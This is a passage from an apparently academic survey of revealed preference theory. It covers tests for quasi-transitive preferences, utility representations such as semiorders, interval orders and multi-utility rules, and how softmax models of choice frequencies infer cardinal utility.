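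The conditions are also sufficient. Suppose again that *x* is revealed strictly better than *y*, and *y* than *z*. By Q-congruence, the person never accepts *z* when *x* is available. The pair {*x*, *z*} is on record, and the person must accept something from it, so they accept *x*. So *x* is revealed strictly better than *z*, and the revealed relation is quasi-transitive. It is complete because every pair is on record. It also reproduces the choices, because an accepted option is by definition revealed at least as good as everything in its menu, and D-congruence ensures that the person accepts every option that is revealed at least as good as everything in the menu.

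The revealed relation is also the only complete preference that fits the choices, since the previous section's argument for uniqueness on a base domain did not use transitivity.

Choices from pairs therefore determine the preference, and the observer can use any larger menu to test it. Suppose a person chooses *b* over *a* and *c* over *a*, accepts both *b* and *c* from {*b*, *c*}, and then accepts all three from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The choices from pairs are consistent with one another, but they make *a* the worst option, so the person should have rejected it from the larger menu. These choices violate D-congruence because the revealed relation includes comparisons from every menu. Bossert and colleagues show that a version of the conditions restricted to choices from pairs would not rule them out.

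They also show that an observer can test for a weak order using all the pairs, without the triples that Sen's result required. The test requires that if *x* is revealed at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, the person accepts *x* from any menu that contains *x* and from which they accept *z*. With ten options, 45 pairs are therefore enough to test for either kind of preference, but the two tests differ in how many of those pairs the observer can leave out.

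### Rejections with more than one explanation

When some pairs are missing, an option that is revealed strictly better than another may not really be better. The following choices have the same structure as an example in the 2001 paper by Bossert and colleagues, with dishes in place of their letters:

| Menu | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| soup, salad, pie | soup, pie | salad |
| salad, pasta, curry | salad, curry | pasta |
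| pasta, soup, stew | pasta, stew | soup |

Soup is revealed strictly better than salad, salad than pasta, and pasta than soup. This cycle violates Q-congruence, but the choices are consistent with a quasi-transitive preference in which the diner prefers pie to salad, curry to pasta and stew to soup, and is otherwise indifferent. The diner rejected salad because pie was available, rather than because of soup.

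Under a quasi-transitive preference and with finite menus, the observer can conclude only that each rejected option is worse than at least one accepted option. Under a weak order, every accepted option is better than every rejected one. A rejected option must be worse than something in the menu. If the person also rejected that better option, then something else is better still, and quasi-transitivity makes it better than the first option too. Strict preferences cannot form a cycle, so in a finite menu this sequence ends at an option that the person accepted.

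When the person accepts only one option from a menu, that option must therefore be better than all the others. If the diner had accepted only soup, only salad and only pasta from these three menus, the cycle would be a real cycle of preference, and no quasi-transitive preference would fit the choices. The inference that an accepted option is better than a rejected one is unreliable only when the person accepts several options from a menu, which is common when people cannot detect small differences.

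### Why Richter's test has no counterpart

Richter's test for weak orders uses the transitive closure, the smallest transitive relation that contains all the direct revelations. If the closure conflicts with the choices, no weak order fits them.

Quasi-transitivity has no such closure. Bossert and colleagues give an example in the 2023 paper with *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *a* ∼ *c*, which is not quasi-transitive. An enlargement may add judgements that one option is at least as good as another, but it may not remove any. Adding that *b* is at least as good as *a* turns *a* ≻ *b* into indifference and makes the relation quasi-transitive. Adding instead that *c* is at least as good as *b* also makes it quasi-transitive. There is no smallest quasi-transitive enlargement, because a smallest one would have to be contained in both of these, and the only judgements they share are those of the original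 relation.

A cycle of strict preferences presents the same problem. Bossert and Suzumura (2005), in *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains*, note that making the cycle *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a* quasi-transitive requires changing at least two of the three strict preferences to indifferences, and that any two will do. The relation itself does not determine which two to change.

The ambiguity disappears if strict preferences must stay strict, as they do in an extension but not in every enlargement. Bossert and colleagues prove that a relation has a smallest quasi-transitive extension if no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. This extension adds a strict preference wherever a chain of strict preferences leads from one option to another. For example, if the relation contains only *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, the extension adds *a* ≻ *c*.

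This minimal extension is still not a closure, because new evidence can remove a conclusion. Suppose the observer learns that *c* is also at least as good as *b*. The relation is now *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ∼ *c*, which is already quasi-transitive, so its minimal extension no longer includes *a* ≻ *c*. With a transitive closure, new revelations can only add links. Using the minimal extension also means assuming that revealed strict preferences are true ones, and the diner's choices show that they may not be.

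### Tests that work without a closure

Bossert and colleagues offer a necessary condition in their 2001 paper. They look for rejections that have only one possible explanation. If the person rejects *y* from a menu, and *y* is revealed at least as good as everything else in that menu except *x*, then *x* must be better than *y*. This is how we inferred from the menu {*a*, *b*, *c*} that the coffee drinker prefers *a* to *c*.

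The procedure then links these forced preferences into chains and starts again. Suppose the drinker also prefers a fourth cup, *d*, to *a*. Then *d* is better than *c*, even if he has never faced the two together. If he rejects *d* from {*c*, *d*, *e*}, *c* cannot be the reason, so *e* must be better than *d*. The choices fail the test if the procedure forces *x* to be better than *y* when *y* is revealed or forced to be at least as good as *x*.

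Choices can pass this test even if no quasi-transitive preference fits them. One example is the diner who accepts only soup, only salad and only pasta from the three menus. None of the rejected dishes is revealed at least as good as all but one of the others on its menu, so the procedure cannot start and produces no conflict.

The previous section reported that the strong axiom guarantees a complete and acyclical preference. Bossert and colleagues cite a stronger result from Suzumura's 1983 book, which is that the preference can also be quasi-transitive. This preference ranks *x* above *y* whenever a chain of options leads from *x* to *y* in which the person accepted each option from a menu where they rejected the next. The resulting strict preference is transitive, and the axiom ensures that it never ranks an available option above an accepted one. The axiom is sufficient for a quasi-transitive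 preference but not necessary, because such a preference also fits the choices of the diner who accepted two dishes from each menu, and those choices violate the axiom.

Bossert and Suzumura closed the gap between the two kinds of test with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For each rejection, the observer names an option from the same menu as the one that ruled the rejected option out. The choices fit a complete quasi-transitive preference exactly when the observer can do this for all rejections at once while satisfying two requirements:

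- **Indirect irreversibility:** the explanations never form a cycle, as they would if soup ruled out salad, salad ruled out pasta, and pasta ruled out soup.
- **Indirect exclusion:** if a chain of explanations leads from *x* down to *y*, the person never accepts *y* from a menu containing *x*.

In the dishes example, each of the three rejections has two accepted dishes that could explain it, so there are eight combinations. Four of them work. In one of these, pie, curry and stew explain all three rejections. In each of the other three, one of soup, salad and pasta explains one rejection. The other four combinations fail. For example, if soup explains the rejection of salad and salad explains the rejection of pasta, then soup must be better than pasta, but the diner accepted pasta when soup was available. Each combination that works produces a preference that fits the choices, so the observer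 also learns some of the identified set from this test.

Bossert and Suzumura expect two objections to conditions that require something to exist: that they are too close to requiring that a preference exists, and that they are hard to check. They consider the first a matter of judgement. They answer the second by saying that conditions on all cases are no easier to check, and that a search for one suitable set of explanations can stop when it finds one. But if no suitable set exists, a simple search has to try every combination, and there are about 3.5 billion combinations for twenty rejections with three possible explanations each.

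For weak orders, a regular pattern of menus simplifies the test. If the union of any observed menus is also an observed menu, the weak axiom is enough. In *Domain Closedness Conditions and Rational Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2005) looked for similar simplifications under weaker forms of coherence. Closing the collection of menus under unions produced one new implication between the different kinds of rationalisation, and closing it under intersections produced none. The new implication does not concern preferences that are complete and reflexive. Still, adding unions can help with identification. In the coffee example, the union of {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} settles how *a* compares with *c*.

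The sufficient condition in the 2023 paper by Bossert and colleagues uses the minimal extension. It starts from the direct revelations and adds links in two steps:

1. Wherever a chain of revelations leads from *x* to *y*, and *y* is directly revealed at least as good as *x*, add that *x* is at least as good as *y*. This removes the cycles that would allow a money pump.
2. Wherever a chain of strict preferences leads from *x* to *y*, add a link from *x* to *y*.

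The condition requires the person to accept any option that now counts as at least as good as everything in an observed menu. If the choices satisfy it, a quasi-transitive relation rationalises them through its greatest elements. But this relation may be incomplete, and sometimes no complete one exists. Suppose a person accepts both options from {*a*, *b*} and from {*a*, *c*}, but only *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. These choices satisfy the condition, and they make sense if the person cannot compare *b* with *c* and accepts only options that are at least as good as everything else. A complete preference cannot rationalise them. Neither *b* nor *c* is worse than *a*, so *c* would have to be better than *b* to explain why *b* is rejected, and *b* better than *c* to explain why *c* is rejected. The strong axiom is therefore the more useful sufficient condition for an observer who assumes completeness.

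### How hard the test is to compute

Testing for a weak order is fast even when menus are missing. A computer can find the transitive closure in time roughly cubic in the number of options, then check it against each menu. Testing for a quasi-transitive preference is also fast on a base domain, because Q-congruence involves only three options at a time.

On arbitrary menus, testing for a quasi-transitive preference is NP-complete. A proposed preference is easy to check, but no known method is fast at finding one, or at showing that there is none, in every case. The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a record of choices. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", each with three different variables, and we ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The translation takes three steps:

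1. For each variable *p*, create three options called *p*, *p*-true and *p*-false. The person accepts *p*-true and *p*-false from the menu of all three and rejects *p*, so at least one of the accepted options is better than *p*.
2. For each clause, create an option *k*. The person rejects *k* from a menu that also contains the options for the clause's three variables and accepts those three, so at least one of them is better than *k*.
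3. If the clause contains *p*, add the menu {*k*, *p*-false}. If it contains "not *p*", add {*k*, *p*-true} instead. The person accepts both options from each of these pairs.

Suppose a clause contains *p*, and *p* is the option that is better than *k*. Then *p*-false cannot be better than *p*, because quasi-transitivity would make *p*-false better than *k* too. So *p*-true is better than *p*, and we can read the variable as true, satisfying the clause. The same reasoning covers "not *p*", with *p*-true and *p*-false exchanged. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies every clause gives a quasi-transitive preference that fits the choices. A fast general test for quasi-transitive preferences would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

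The proof uses menus of at most four options, so keeping menus small does not make the general problem easy. Small data sets are manageable, and many larger ones may be too. An observer can first check the strong axiom and run the recursive test, then search for explanations only if the choices violate the axiom but pass the test.

### Indifference or indecision

All these tests assume that the person can compare any two options. Choices cannot verify this assumption, because a transitive but incomplete preference can produce the same choices as a complete quasi-transitive one (see the opening section).

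Bossert and colleagues make such an incomplete preference complete by replacing every missing comparison with indifference, which leaves the strict preferences unchanged.

The observer can therefore identify at most the strict part of the preference. On three options there are 29 transitive and reflexive preferences, complete or not, but they produce only 19 different patterns of choice. For instance, five of the 29 fit a person who accepts everything from every menu. The person may be indifferent among all three options, unable to compare any two of them, or indifferent between two and unable to compare the third with either, which can happen in three ways.

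If the preference behind the three-cup record is transitive, the drinker cannot be indifferent between *a* and *b*, because *a* ≻ *c* would then imply *b* ≻ *c*, and he cannot be indifferent between *b* and *c* either. The only transitive preference that fits has *a* ≻ *c* and *b* non-comparable with both. The only complete quasi-transitive preference that fits also has *a* ≻ *c*, but *b* is indifferent to both. An observer who assumes transitivity and one who assumes completeness would each identify a unique preference from the same choices, but they would disagree about *b*.

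Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecision. They replace the weak axiom with a weaker one, which requires that if a person rejects *y* from a menu, they accept some *x* from that menu and never accept *y* from any menu containing *x*. The weaker axiom allows the three-cup choices, including the choice of *a* and *b* from all three cups.

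They propose to count a person as indifferent between two options only if whatever is better than one is also better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is also worse than the other. Someone who accepts both options from a pair but treats them differently when a third option is available is indecisive between them. By this test, the coffee drinker is indecisive between *b* and *c*, because he prefers *a* to *c* but not to *b*. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) studies the same problem with data from a laboratory experiment.

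The proposal assumes that indifference is transitive, since interchangeable options must compare in the same way with everything else. It also assumes what Eliaz and Ok call regularity, which means that a person who cannot compare two options must rank them differently against some third option. Regularity selects exactly one of the transitive preferences that fit each of the 19 patterns. For the person who accepts everything, it selects indifference among all three options. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that regularity places no further restriction on choices, so no choices that fit a transitive preference can count against it.

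The observer also needs to see the drinker choose from {*a*, *c*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If both menus are missing, the drinker accepts everything he is offered, so his choices show no sign of indecision.

The assumption that indifference is transitive matters most here. Luce's drinker accepts both *b* and *c* because he cannot taste the difference, but Eliaz and Ok's test would count this as indecision. The test can separate indifference from indecision for an observer who has other grounds for believing that indifference is transitive. But Luce's explanation fits the same choices, so the observer would need other evidence, such as a taste test, to decide between the two explanations.

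## Which utility functions a quasi-transitive preference allows

Even an observer who knows someone's complete quasi-transitive preference may find no ordinary utility function that represents it. Such functions exist only for weak orders, and the three-cup preference is not a weak order.

Theorists have therefore proposed other rules for deriving preferences from numbers. The table shows how many of the 219 complete quasi-transitive preferences on four options each rule can represent.

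| Representation | Rule | Preferences covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility | *x* ≻ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) | 75 |
| Constant margin | *x* ≻ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + 1 | 183 |
| Margin that varies by option | *x* ≻ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *m*(*y*) | 207 |
| Several utilities | *x* ≻ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) for every *u* in a set | 219 |
| One-way utility | if *x* ≻ *y*, then *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) | 219 |

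### A constant margin

The constant margin fits Luce's explanation of the coffee example, in which the drinker notices a difference only if it is large enough. Utilities of 1.4, 0.7 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* represent the three-cup preference, because neighbouring cups differ by 0.7, less than the margin of 1, while *a* and *c* differ by 1.4. The size of the margin is only a choice of unit, because dividing every utility by 5 turns a margin of 5 into a margin of 1.

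Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, showed that a preference on a finite set has such a function exactly when it is one of Luce's semiorders. When a preference has such a function, *w* ≻ *x* and *x* ≻ *y* together imply that the utilities of *w* and *y* differ by more than 2, so no option *z* can be within 1 of both. Every *z* must therefore be worse than *w* or better than *y*, as the definition of a semiorder requires.

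On an infinite set, a utility function with a constant margin may not exist even when indifference is transitive. Suppose someone always prefers a smaller fine to a larger one, and the possible fines are 1 dollar, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and no fine. An ordinary utility function exists, for example minus the size of the fine. But with a constant margin, each reduction must add more than 1 to the utility, so the utility of no fine would have to exceed every whole number. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, use an ordering of this form to show that a constant margin requires regularity, a condition that rules out endless sequences of improvements below a fixed option and endless sequences of deteriorations above one.

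With a constant margin of 1, the three-cup preference also fixes the order of the utilities. Utility can rise by at most 1 from *c* to *b* and by at most 1 from *b* to *a*, but it must rise by more than 1 in total. Both rises must therefore be positive, so *a* has a higher utility than *b*, and *b* a higher utility than *c*, even though the drinker cannot tell *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*.

This ranking comes from comparisons with third options. *x* must have a higher utility than *y* if some option is worse than *x* but not worse than *y*, or better than *y* but not better than *x*. *The transitive core* (2018) uses such comparisons to extract a transitive ranking from any complete preference, as a guide to a person's welfare when their choices are not transitive. In this ranking, *x* is at least as good as *y* if *x* is better than everything that *y* is better than, and everything better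 than *x* is also better than *y*. For the three cups, the ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*. With a constant margin, the order of two options is undetermined only if they compare in the same way with every other option.

The preference determines much less about the sizes of the steps. The three-cup preference can be represented by utilities of 1.01, 0.01 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, or by 1.01, 1 and 0. The step from *b* to *a* is a hundred times as large as the step from *c* to *b* in the first case, and a hundredth as large in the second. The ratio can be any positive number, so the utility function is not cardinally unique.

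Adding more options narrows the range of possible utility functions, but may never leave only one. Suppose someone prefers one sum of money to another exactly when it is larger by more than a dollar. Both *u*(*x*) = *x* and *v*(*x*) = *x* + sin(2π*x*)/10, which adds a small wave that repeats every dollar, represent this preference. Since *v* always increases, and *v*(*x* + 1) = *v*(*x*) + 1, it predicts the same choices as *u* between any two sums. But *v* rises by 0.35 over the first 25 cents and by 0.15 over the next 25, whereas *u* rises by 0.25 each time. An observer who saw choices between all possible sums still could not tell which function is right. Georgescu-Roegen's objection to Armstrong, that intransitive indifference does not imply cardinal utility, holds even in this favourable case.

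### A margin that varies by option

A constant margin is compatible with some variation in people's powers of discrimination. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* recalls Weber's law of 1834, by which the just noticeable difference is proportional to the level of the stimulus. Someone who notices a tenth of a gram of sugar added to one gram would then need a whole gram added to ten grams. Taking logarithms turns this proportional margin into a constant one, which the theory allows because it does not require utility to be measured in grams.

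Other preferences require a margin that varies. Suppose someone prefers 30 dollars to 20 and 20 to 10, but is indifferent between each of these sums and a sealed box with unknown contents. With a constant margin of 1, the utilities of 30 and 10 dollars would differ by more than 2, but the box's utility would have to be within 1 of both, which is impossible.

The remedy is to give each option an interval of utilities. In the notation of *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), option *i* has a lower value ℓ(*i*) and an upper value *h*(*i*), and the difference between them is a threshold of perception. The person prefers *x* to *y* if *x*'s whole interval lies above *y*'s, so that ℓ(*x*) > *h*(*y*). For example, the box could have the interval from 5 to 35, and each sum of money could have a single point. The interval rule is the same as the rule with *m*(*y*)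 in the table, with ℓ as the utility and the length of *y*'s interval as the margin.

Preferences of this kind are interval orders, which Peter Fishburn studied in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*. On a finite set, such intervals exist if and only if the preference meets the first of Luce's two conditions: if *w* ≻ *x* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *w* ≻ *z* or *y* ≻ *x*. Infinite sets again need further conditions. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) shows that a weak form of continuity guarantees continuous lower and upper values on a large class of spaces, including bundles of finitely many divisible goods.

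Intervals determine utility less precisely than a constant margin does. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as cubing every lower and upper value, leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so there is no constant margin to serve as a unit. In the three-cup case, if *a* is at 3 and *c* at 1, the interval for *b* only has to cover 1 to 3, so it could run from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Summarising *b* by the midpoint of its interval would put it below *a* in the first case and far above *a* in the second.

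### Two coffees and two teas

Some quasi-transitive preferences cannot be represented by utility intervals of any length. The person who prefers Colombian coffee to Brazilian and Assam tea to Darjeeling, but is indifferent between any coffee and any tea, has such a preference. Missing data do not explain this, because choices from four pairs were enough to identify the preference in full.

Suppose there were intervals that represented this preference. Then:

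1. ℓ(Colombian) > *h*(Brazilian), because the person prefers Colombian to Brazilian.
2. *h*(Brazilian) ≥ ℓ(Assam), because the person does not prefer Assam to Brazilian.
3. ℓ(Assam) > *h*(Darjeeling), because the person prefers Assam to Darjeeling.
4. *h*(Darjeeling) ≥ ℓ(Colombian), because the person does not prefer Colombian to Darjeeling.

Together, these imply that ℓ(Colombian) is greater than itself, which is impossible. A constant margin is the special case in which all the intervals have the same length, so it cannot represent this preference either. The same argument applies to any four options with this pattern. Four options can be assigned to the pattern in 12 ways, which give the 12 preferences in the table that varying margins cannot represent.

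A margin that depended on both options in a pair would fit the person's preferences but explain nothing, because it would only list them. The observer could choose any utilities that respect the person's two strict preferences, set the margin at zero for those two pairs, and make it very large for all the others.

### Several utility functions that must agree

The coffee and tea preference makes sense if the person has more than one standard of comparison. Two utility functions can represent it:

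| | Colombian | Brazilian | Assam | Darjeeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *u*₂ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Both functions rank Colombian above Brazilian and Assam above Darjeeling. Their rankings differ for every pair of one coffee and one tea, and these are exactly the pairs between which the person is indifferent.

Economists developed multi-utility representations of this kind mainly for incomplete preferences. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) studies sets of utility functions for which *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when every function in the set gives *x* at least as high a utility as *y*. Evren and Ok find that such sets exist under weak conditions, except when the set must be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, any transitive and reflexive preference has such a set. It can consist of one function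 for each option *z*, equal to 1 for options at least as good as *z* and 0 for all others. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, transitivity ensures that no function puts *y* above *x*. Otherwise, the function for *y* gives 1 to *y* and 0 to *x*.

But as Bosi and colleagues point out, only transitive preferences can have this representation. If every function ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then every function ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. Evren and Ok's rule therefore fits the three-cup record only if *b* is non-comparable with both *a* and *c*.

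To represent a complete preference with intransitive indifference, the rule must require the utility functions to agree only for strict preference, as in the coffee and tea example. The person then counts *x* as at least as good as *y* if at least one function ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Palasek (2015), in *Continuous Euclidean Embeddings of Incomplete Preferences*, calls such a preference justifiable. Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, use the same word for the preferences of a person who is unsure about probabilities and prefers one action to another if some plausible set of probabilities favours it.

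With finitely many options, this rule can represent every complete quasi-transitive preference. Lahiri (1999), in *A Note on Numerical Representations of Quasi-Transitive Binary Relations*, derives such representations from the result that these preferences are intersections of weak orders. This holds for strict preference, which requires every order to rank one option above the other. It cannot hold in general for "at least as good as", because that relation may be intransitive, while an intersection of transitive relations is always transitive.

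Many different sets of functions can represent the same preference. For the three-cup preference, one function could rank the cups *b*, *a*, *c* and another *a*, *c*, *b*. The observer could add a third function that ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* without changing any prediction. Another pair that works has one function that ties *a* with *b* above *c*, and one that ties *b* with *c* below *a*. The observer therefore cannot tell from the choices how many standards the drinker has or what they are. Palasek notes that, by a 1941 theorem of Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller, there is no general limit on how many functions a preference may need.

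Palasek also doubts that the functions represent separate considerations in the person's mind. Suppose a shopper prefers any bundle with more bread or milk and no less of the other. If one function measured bread and another measured milk, the rule would wrongly imply that the shopper is indifferent to an extra loaf, because the milk function would have the same value with or without it. Other functions, such as weighted sums of the two amounts, could represent the shopper's preference, but they would not measure bread and milk separately. This seems a good reason to treat the functions as a way of recording the preference rather than as a description of how the person decides.

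In *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, Nishimura and Ok (2016) go further and group the functions into several sets. An option *x* is at least as good as *y* if, in at least one set, every function ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Equivalently, if we find the smallest difference *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) within each set *U*, the largest of these minimums must be at least zero. For the three cups, two sets are enough, one containing only the ranking *b*, *a*, *c* and the other only *a*, *c*, *b*.

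They prove that every reflexive preference has such a representation, and that the functions can be continuous if the preference is continuous and the options form a compact metric space. The preference need not be complete or even acyclical. For example, three sets of two rankings represent the cycle *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a*:

- *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *a*, *b*, which agree only that *a* is better than *b*;
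- *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a*, which agree only that *b* is better than *c*;
- *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *a*, *b*, which agree only that *c* is better than *a*.

An observer learns nothing about the person from the existence of this representation, because every reflexive preference has one. Bosi and colleagues also object that constructing it requires a great deal of information. They suggest functions that assign utilities to only some of the options. For the three cups, one function could tie *a* with *b*, another *b* with *c*, and a third could put *a* above *c*. With only three options, this amounts to writing down the three comparisons.

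### One-way utility

A one-way utility function gives *x* a higher value than *y* whenever *x* ≻ *y* but need not give indifferent options equal values. Richter in 1966 and Bezalel Peleg in 1970 gave sufficient conditions for such a function to exist. If the set of options is finite or countable, every quasi-transitive preference has one.

*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the exact condition for a representation to exist on any set of options. Its definition of a representation also requires indifferent options to have equal utilities, so the three-cup preference has none. But if we keep only the strict preferences and treat all other pairs as non-comparable, the relation is transitive and the theorem applies. A one-way utility then exists if and only if the relation is separable, which roughly means that countably many layers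 of options are enough to separate the better option from the worse one in every strict preference. The lexicographic preference over bread and milk is not separable, so it has no one-way utility either.

The option with the highest one-way utility in a menu is always acceptable, because any better option would have a higher utility. But an acceptable option need not have the highest utility. If *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, maximising utility picks only *a* from {*a*, *b*}, although the drinker accepts both.

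Gorno and Monteiro show that for each menu, some one-way utility is maximised by exactly the acceptable options, but different menus may need different functions. For the three cups, maximising a single one-way utility cannot reproduce all the drinker's choices. A function that did so would be an ordinary utility function, which cannot exist here because the drinker's indifference is not transitive.

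We can also infer little from a one-way utility about the preference behind it. For the three cups, the utility only has to rank *a* above *c*. It can place *b* above *a*, level with *a*, between the two, level with *c* or below *c*, so even with a complete record, five of the 13 possible rankings remain and the utility is not ordinally unique.

### What choice frequencies add

These representations assume that a person either strictly prefers one option to another or does not. Edwards objected to Armstrong's argument on the grounds that noticing a difference is a matter of frequency. An observer who sees a person choose from the same menu many times can measure how often they choose each option. Many economists and computer scientists use such frequencies to estimate cardinal utilities.

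The standard model of probabilistic choice is softmax, or logit, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Luce proposed a general form of it in 1959. For a choice between *x* and *y*, the probability of choosing *x* is 1/(1 + *e*^(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*))), so the logarithm of the odds of *x* against *y* equals *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*).

Suppose a softmax chooser has utilities of 1.4, 0.7 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*. They choose *a* over *b* 67% of the time, *b* over *c* 67% of the time, and *a* over *c* 80% of the time. An observer who counts an option as preferred only when the person chooses it more than 75% of the time gets the three-cup preference. The log-odds of 75% are about 1.1, so the cutoff works like a constant margin of about 1.1 in utility. Any fixed cutoff of at least 50% turns softmax choices into a semiorder, so softmax with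 such a cutoff cannot generate the coffee and tea preference.

The frequencies contain more information than the preference the observer derives from them. The same frequencies give the strict ranking *a*, *b*, *c* with a cutoff of 60%, but make the person appear indifferent among all three with a cutoff of 85%. Under softmax, the frequencies determine the utility differences, so utility is unique up to an added constant. If the observer does not know how noisy the chooser is, the unit of utility is also undetermined, but the ratios between differences remain fixed, so utility is cardinally unique.

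With softmax, an observer can also predict choices from a menu that was never offered. The odds are about 2 to 1 for *a* against *b* and for *b* against *c*, so softmax implies odds of about 4 to 1 for *a* against *c*. The person should therefore choose *a* from {*a*, *c*} about 80% of the time.

In this model, we learn the size of utility differences from the person's mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about training AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. In one of its examples, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action is equally likely to win *r* or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if *r* is more than 10. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will choose winning over safety and safety over losing for any positive *r*, so their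 choices do not show whether the risk is worth taking.

A softmax chooser would choose safety over winning about once in 8,100 choices if *r* is 9 and once in 60,000 if *r* is 11. In principle, an observer could identify *r* from this difference, but few would have enough data to do so.

### Fitting softmax to a threshold chooser

The frequencies support these conclusions only if the person chooses by softmax. Suppose instead that the drinker has a threshold. He cannot tell *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*, so he picks evenly from each of these pairs, but he always chooses *a* over *c*. Asking him directly could produce the same data, since Knox and colleagues count "no preference" as half a choice for each option.

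No finite utilities reproduce these frequencies under softmax. The two even splits imply that all three cups have the same utility, but the drinker always chooses *a* over *c*. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Under softmax, these utilities make the predicted total number of choices of each option equal the observed total. If the observer samples the three pairs equally often, then for every three choices, one from each pair, the drinker chooses *a* 1.5 times on average: half a time against *b* and once against *c*. The fitted model matches this total by predicting that the drinker chooses *a* over *b* 68% of the time and *a* over *c* 82% of the time.

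The table compares the drinker's true frequencies with what softmax predicts from different sets of menus. Predictions for menus that the observer did not use are in bold.

| Menus used | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All three pairs | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Without {*a*, *c*} | 50% | 50% | **50%** |
| Without {*b*, *c*} | 50% | **100%** | 100% |
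| Without {*a*, *b*} | **100%** | 50% | 100% |

Fitting the model to all three pairs gives utilities of about 1.51, 0.76 and 0. These are close to the softmax chooser's 1.4, 0.7 and 0, so an observer who sees only the estimates could easily confuse two people who behave very differently. The difference shows when the model's predictions are compared with the data. In a hundred choices from each pair, the drinker chooses *a* over *c* every time and *a* over *b* about 50 times, but the model predicts 82 and 68. Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large.

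When a menu is missing, this check fails because the model fits the remaining data perfectly. Without {*a*, *c*}, the two even splits make all the utilities equal, so the model predicts an even split between *a* and *c*. Without {*b*, *c*}, the model gives *a* and *b* equal utility and puts *c* infinitely far below them, so it predicts that *b* will always be chosen over *c*. In practice, software would stop at a large finite difference and predict that *b* is chosen nearly 100% of the time.

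The estimates also depend on how often the observer offers each menu. If {*a*, *c*} comes up a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the predictions fall to 54%, 54% and 58%. If it comes up ten times as often, they rise to 84%, 84% and 97%. Between these two cases, the estimated utility difference between *a* and *c* grows from 0.33 to 3.3, although the drinker's preferences are the same. For a true softmax chooser, large samples would give the same utilities whatever the mix of menus.

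The cardinal utilities come from the assumption that log-odds equal utility differences. Even if a person's choice probabilities do depend on utility differences, a different formula would give different utilities. Suppose a person chooses *a* over *b* 60% of the time and *b* over *c* 75% of the time. Under softmax, the step from *c* to *b* is 2.7 times as large as the step from *b* to *a*. If the probability instead rose linearly with the utility difference, it would be 2.5 times as large. The models predict different probabilities of choosing *a* from {*a*, *c*}, 82% under softmax and 85% under the linear model, so an observer who can offer that menu can test them. The probit model, which replaces the softmax curve with one based on the normal distribution, is harder to distinguish from softmax. Their predictions differ by only half a percentage point here, and detecting that would take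 more than 20,000 choices.

For the threshold chooser, the step sizes come entirely from the softmax assumption. Softmax makes the steps from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* equal, at 0.76 each. The drinker would make the same choices if his utilities for *a*, *b* and *c* were 1.01, 0.01 and 0, with a margin of 1. The step from *b* to *a* would then be a hundred times as large as the step from *c* to *b*.

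## Continuity and monotonicity in place of missing menus

An observer who knows only the names of two drinks has to offer them together, or find a chain of choices between them, to learn how they compare. Economists who study purchases usually also know quantities and prices, and many assume that preferences are monotone and continuous. Monotonicity means that people prefer more of every good to less. Continuity means that a strict preference still holds after any small enough change to the two options. With these assumptions, one observed choice can settle many comparisons between options that nobody has offered.

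### Single picks and total indifference

As Dean pointed out, total indifference fits any record of single picks, such as a shopper's receipts. Allowing for intransitive indifference does not solve this problem because, as Dziewulski (2016) notes in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, a semiorder with no strict preferences also fits every record.

The observer therefore has to rule out some preferences in advance. In *Revealed preference and identification*, Gorno (2019) studies this problem in general, allowing for people who choose only some of their best options. He gives conditions on the possible preferences and the available menus that together guarantee identification, and applies them to several standard settings. For bundles of goods, the most common restriction is monotonicity, which rules out indifference among all bundles.

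### Afriat's theorem

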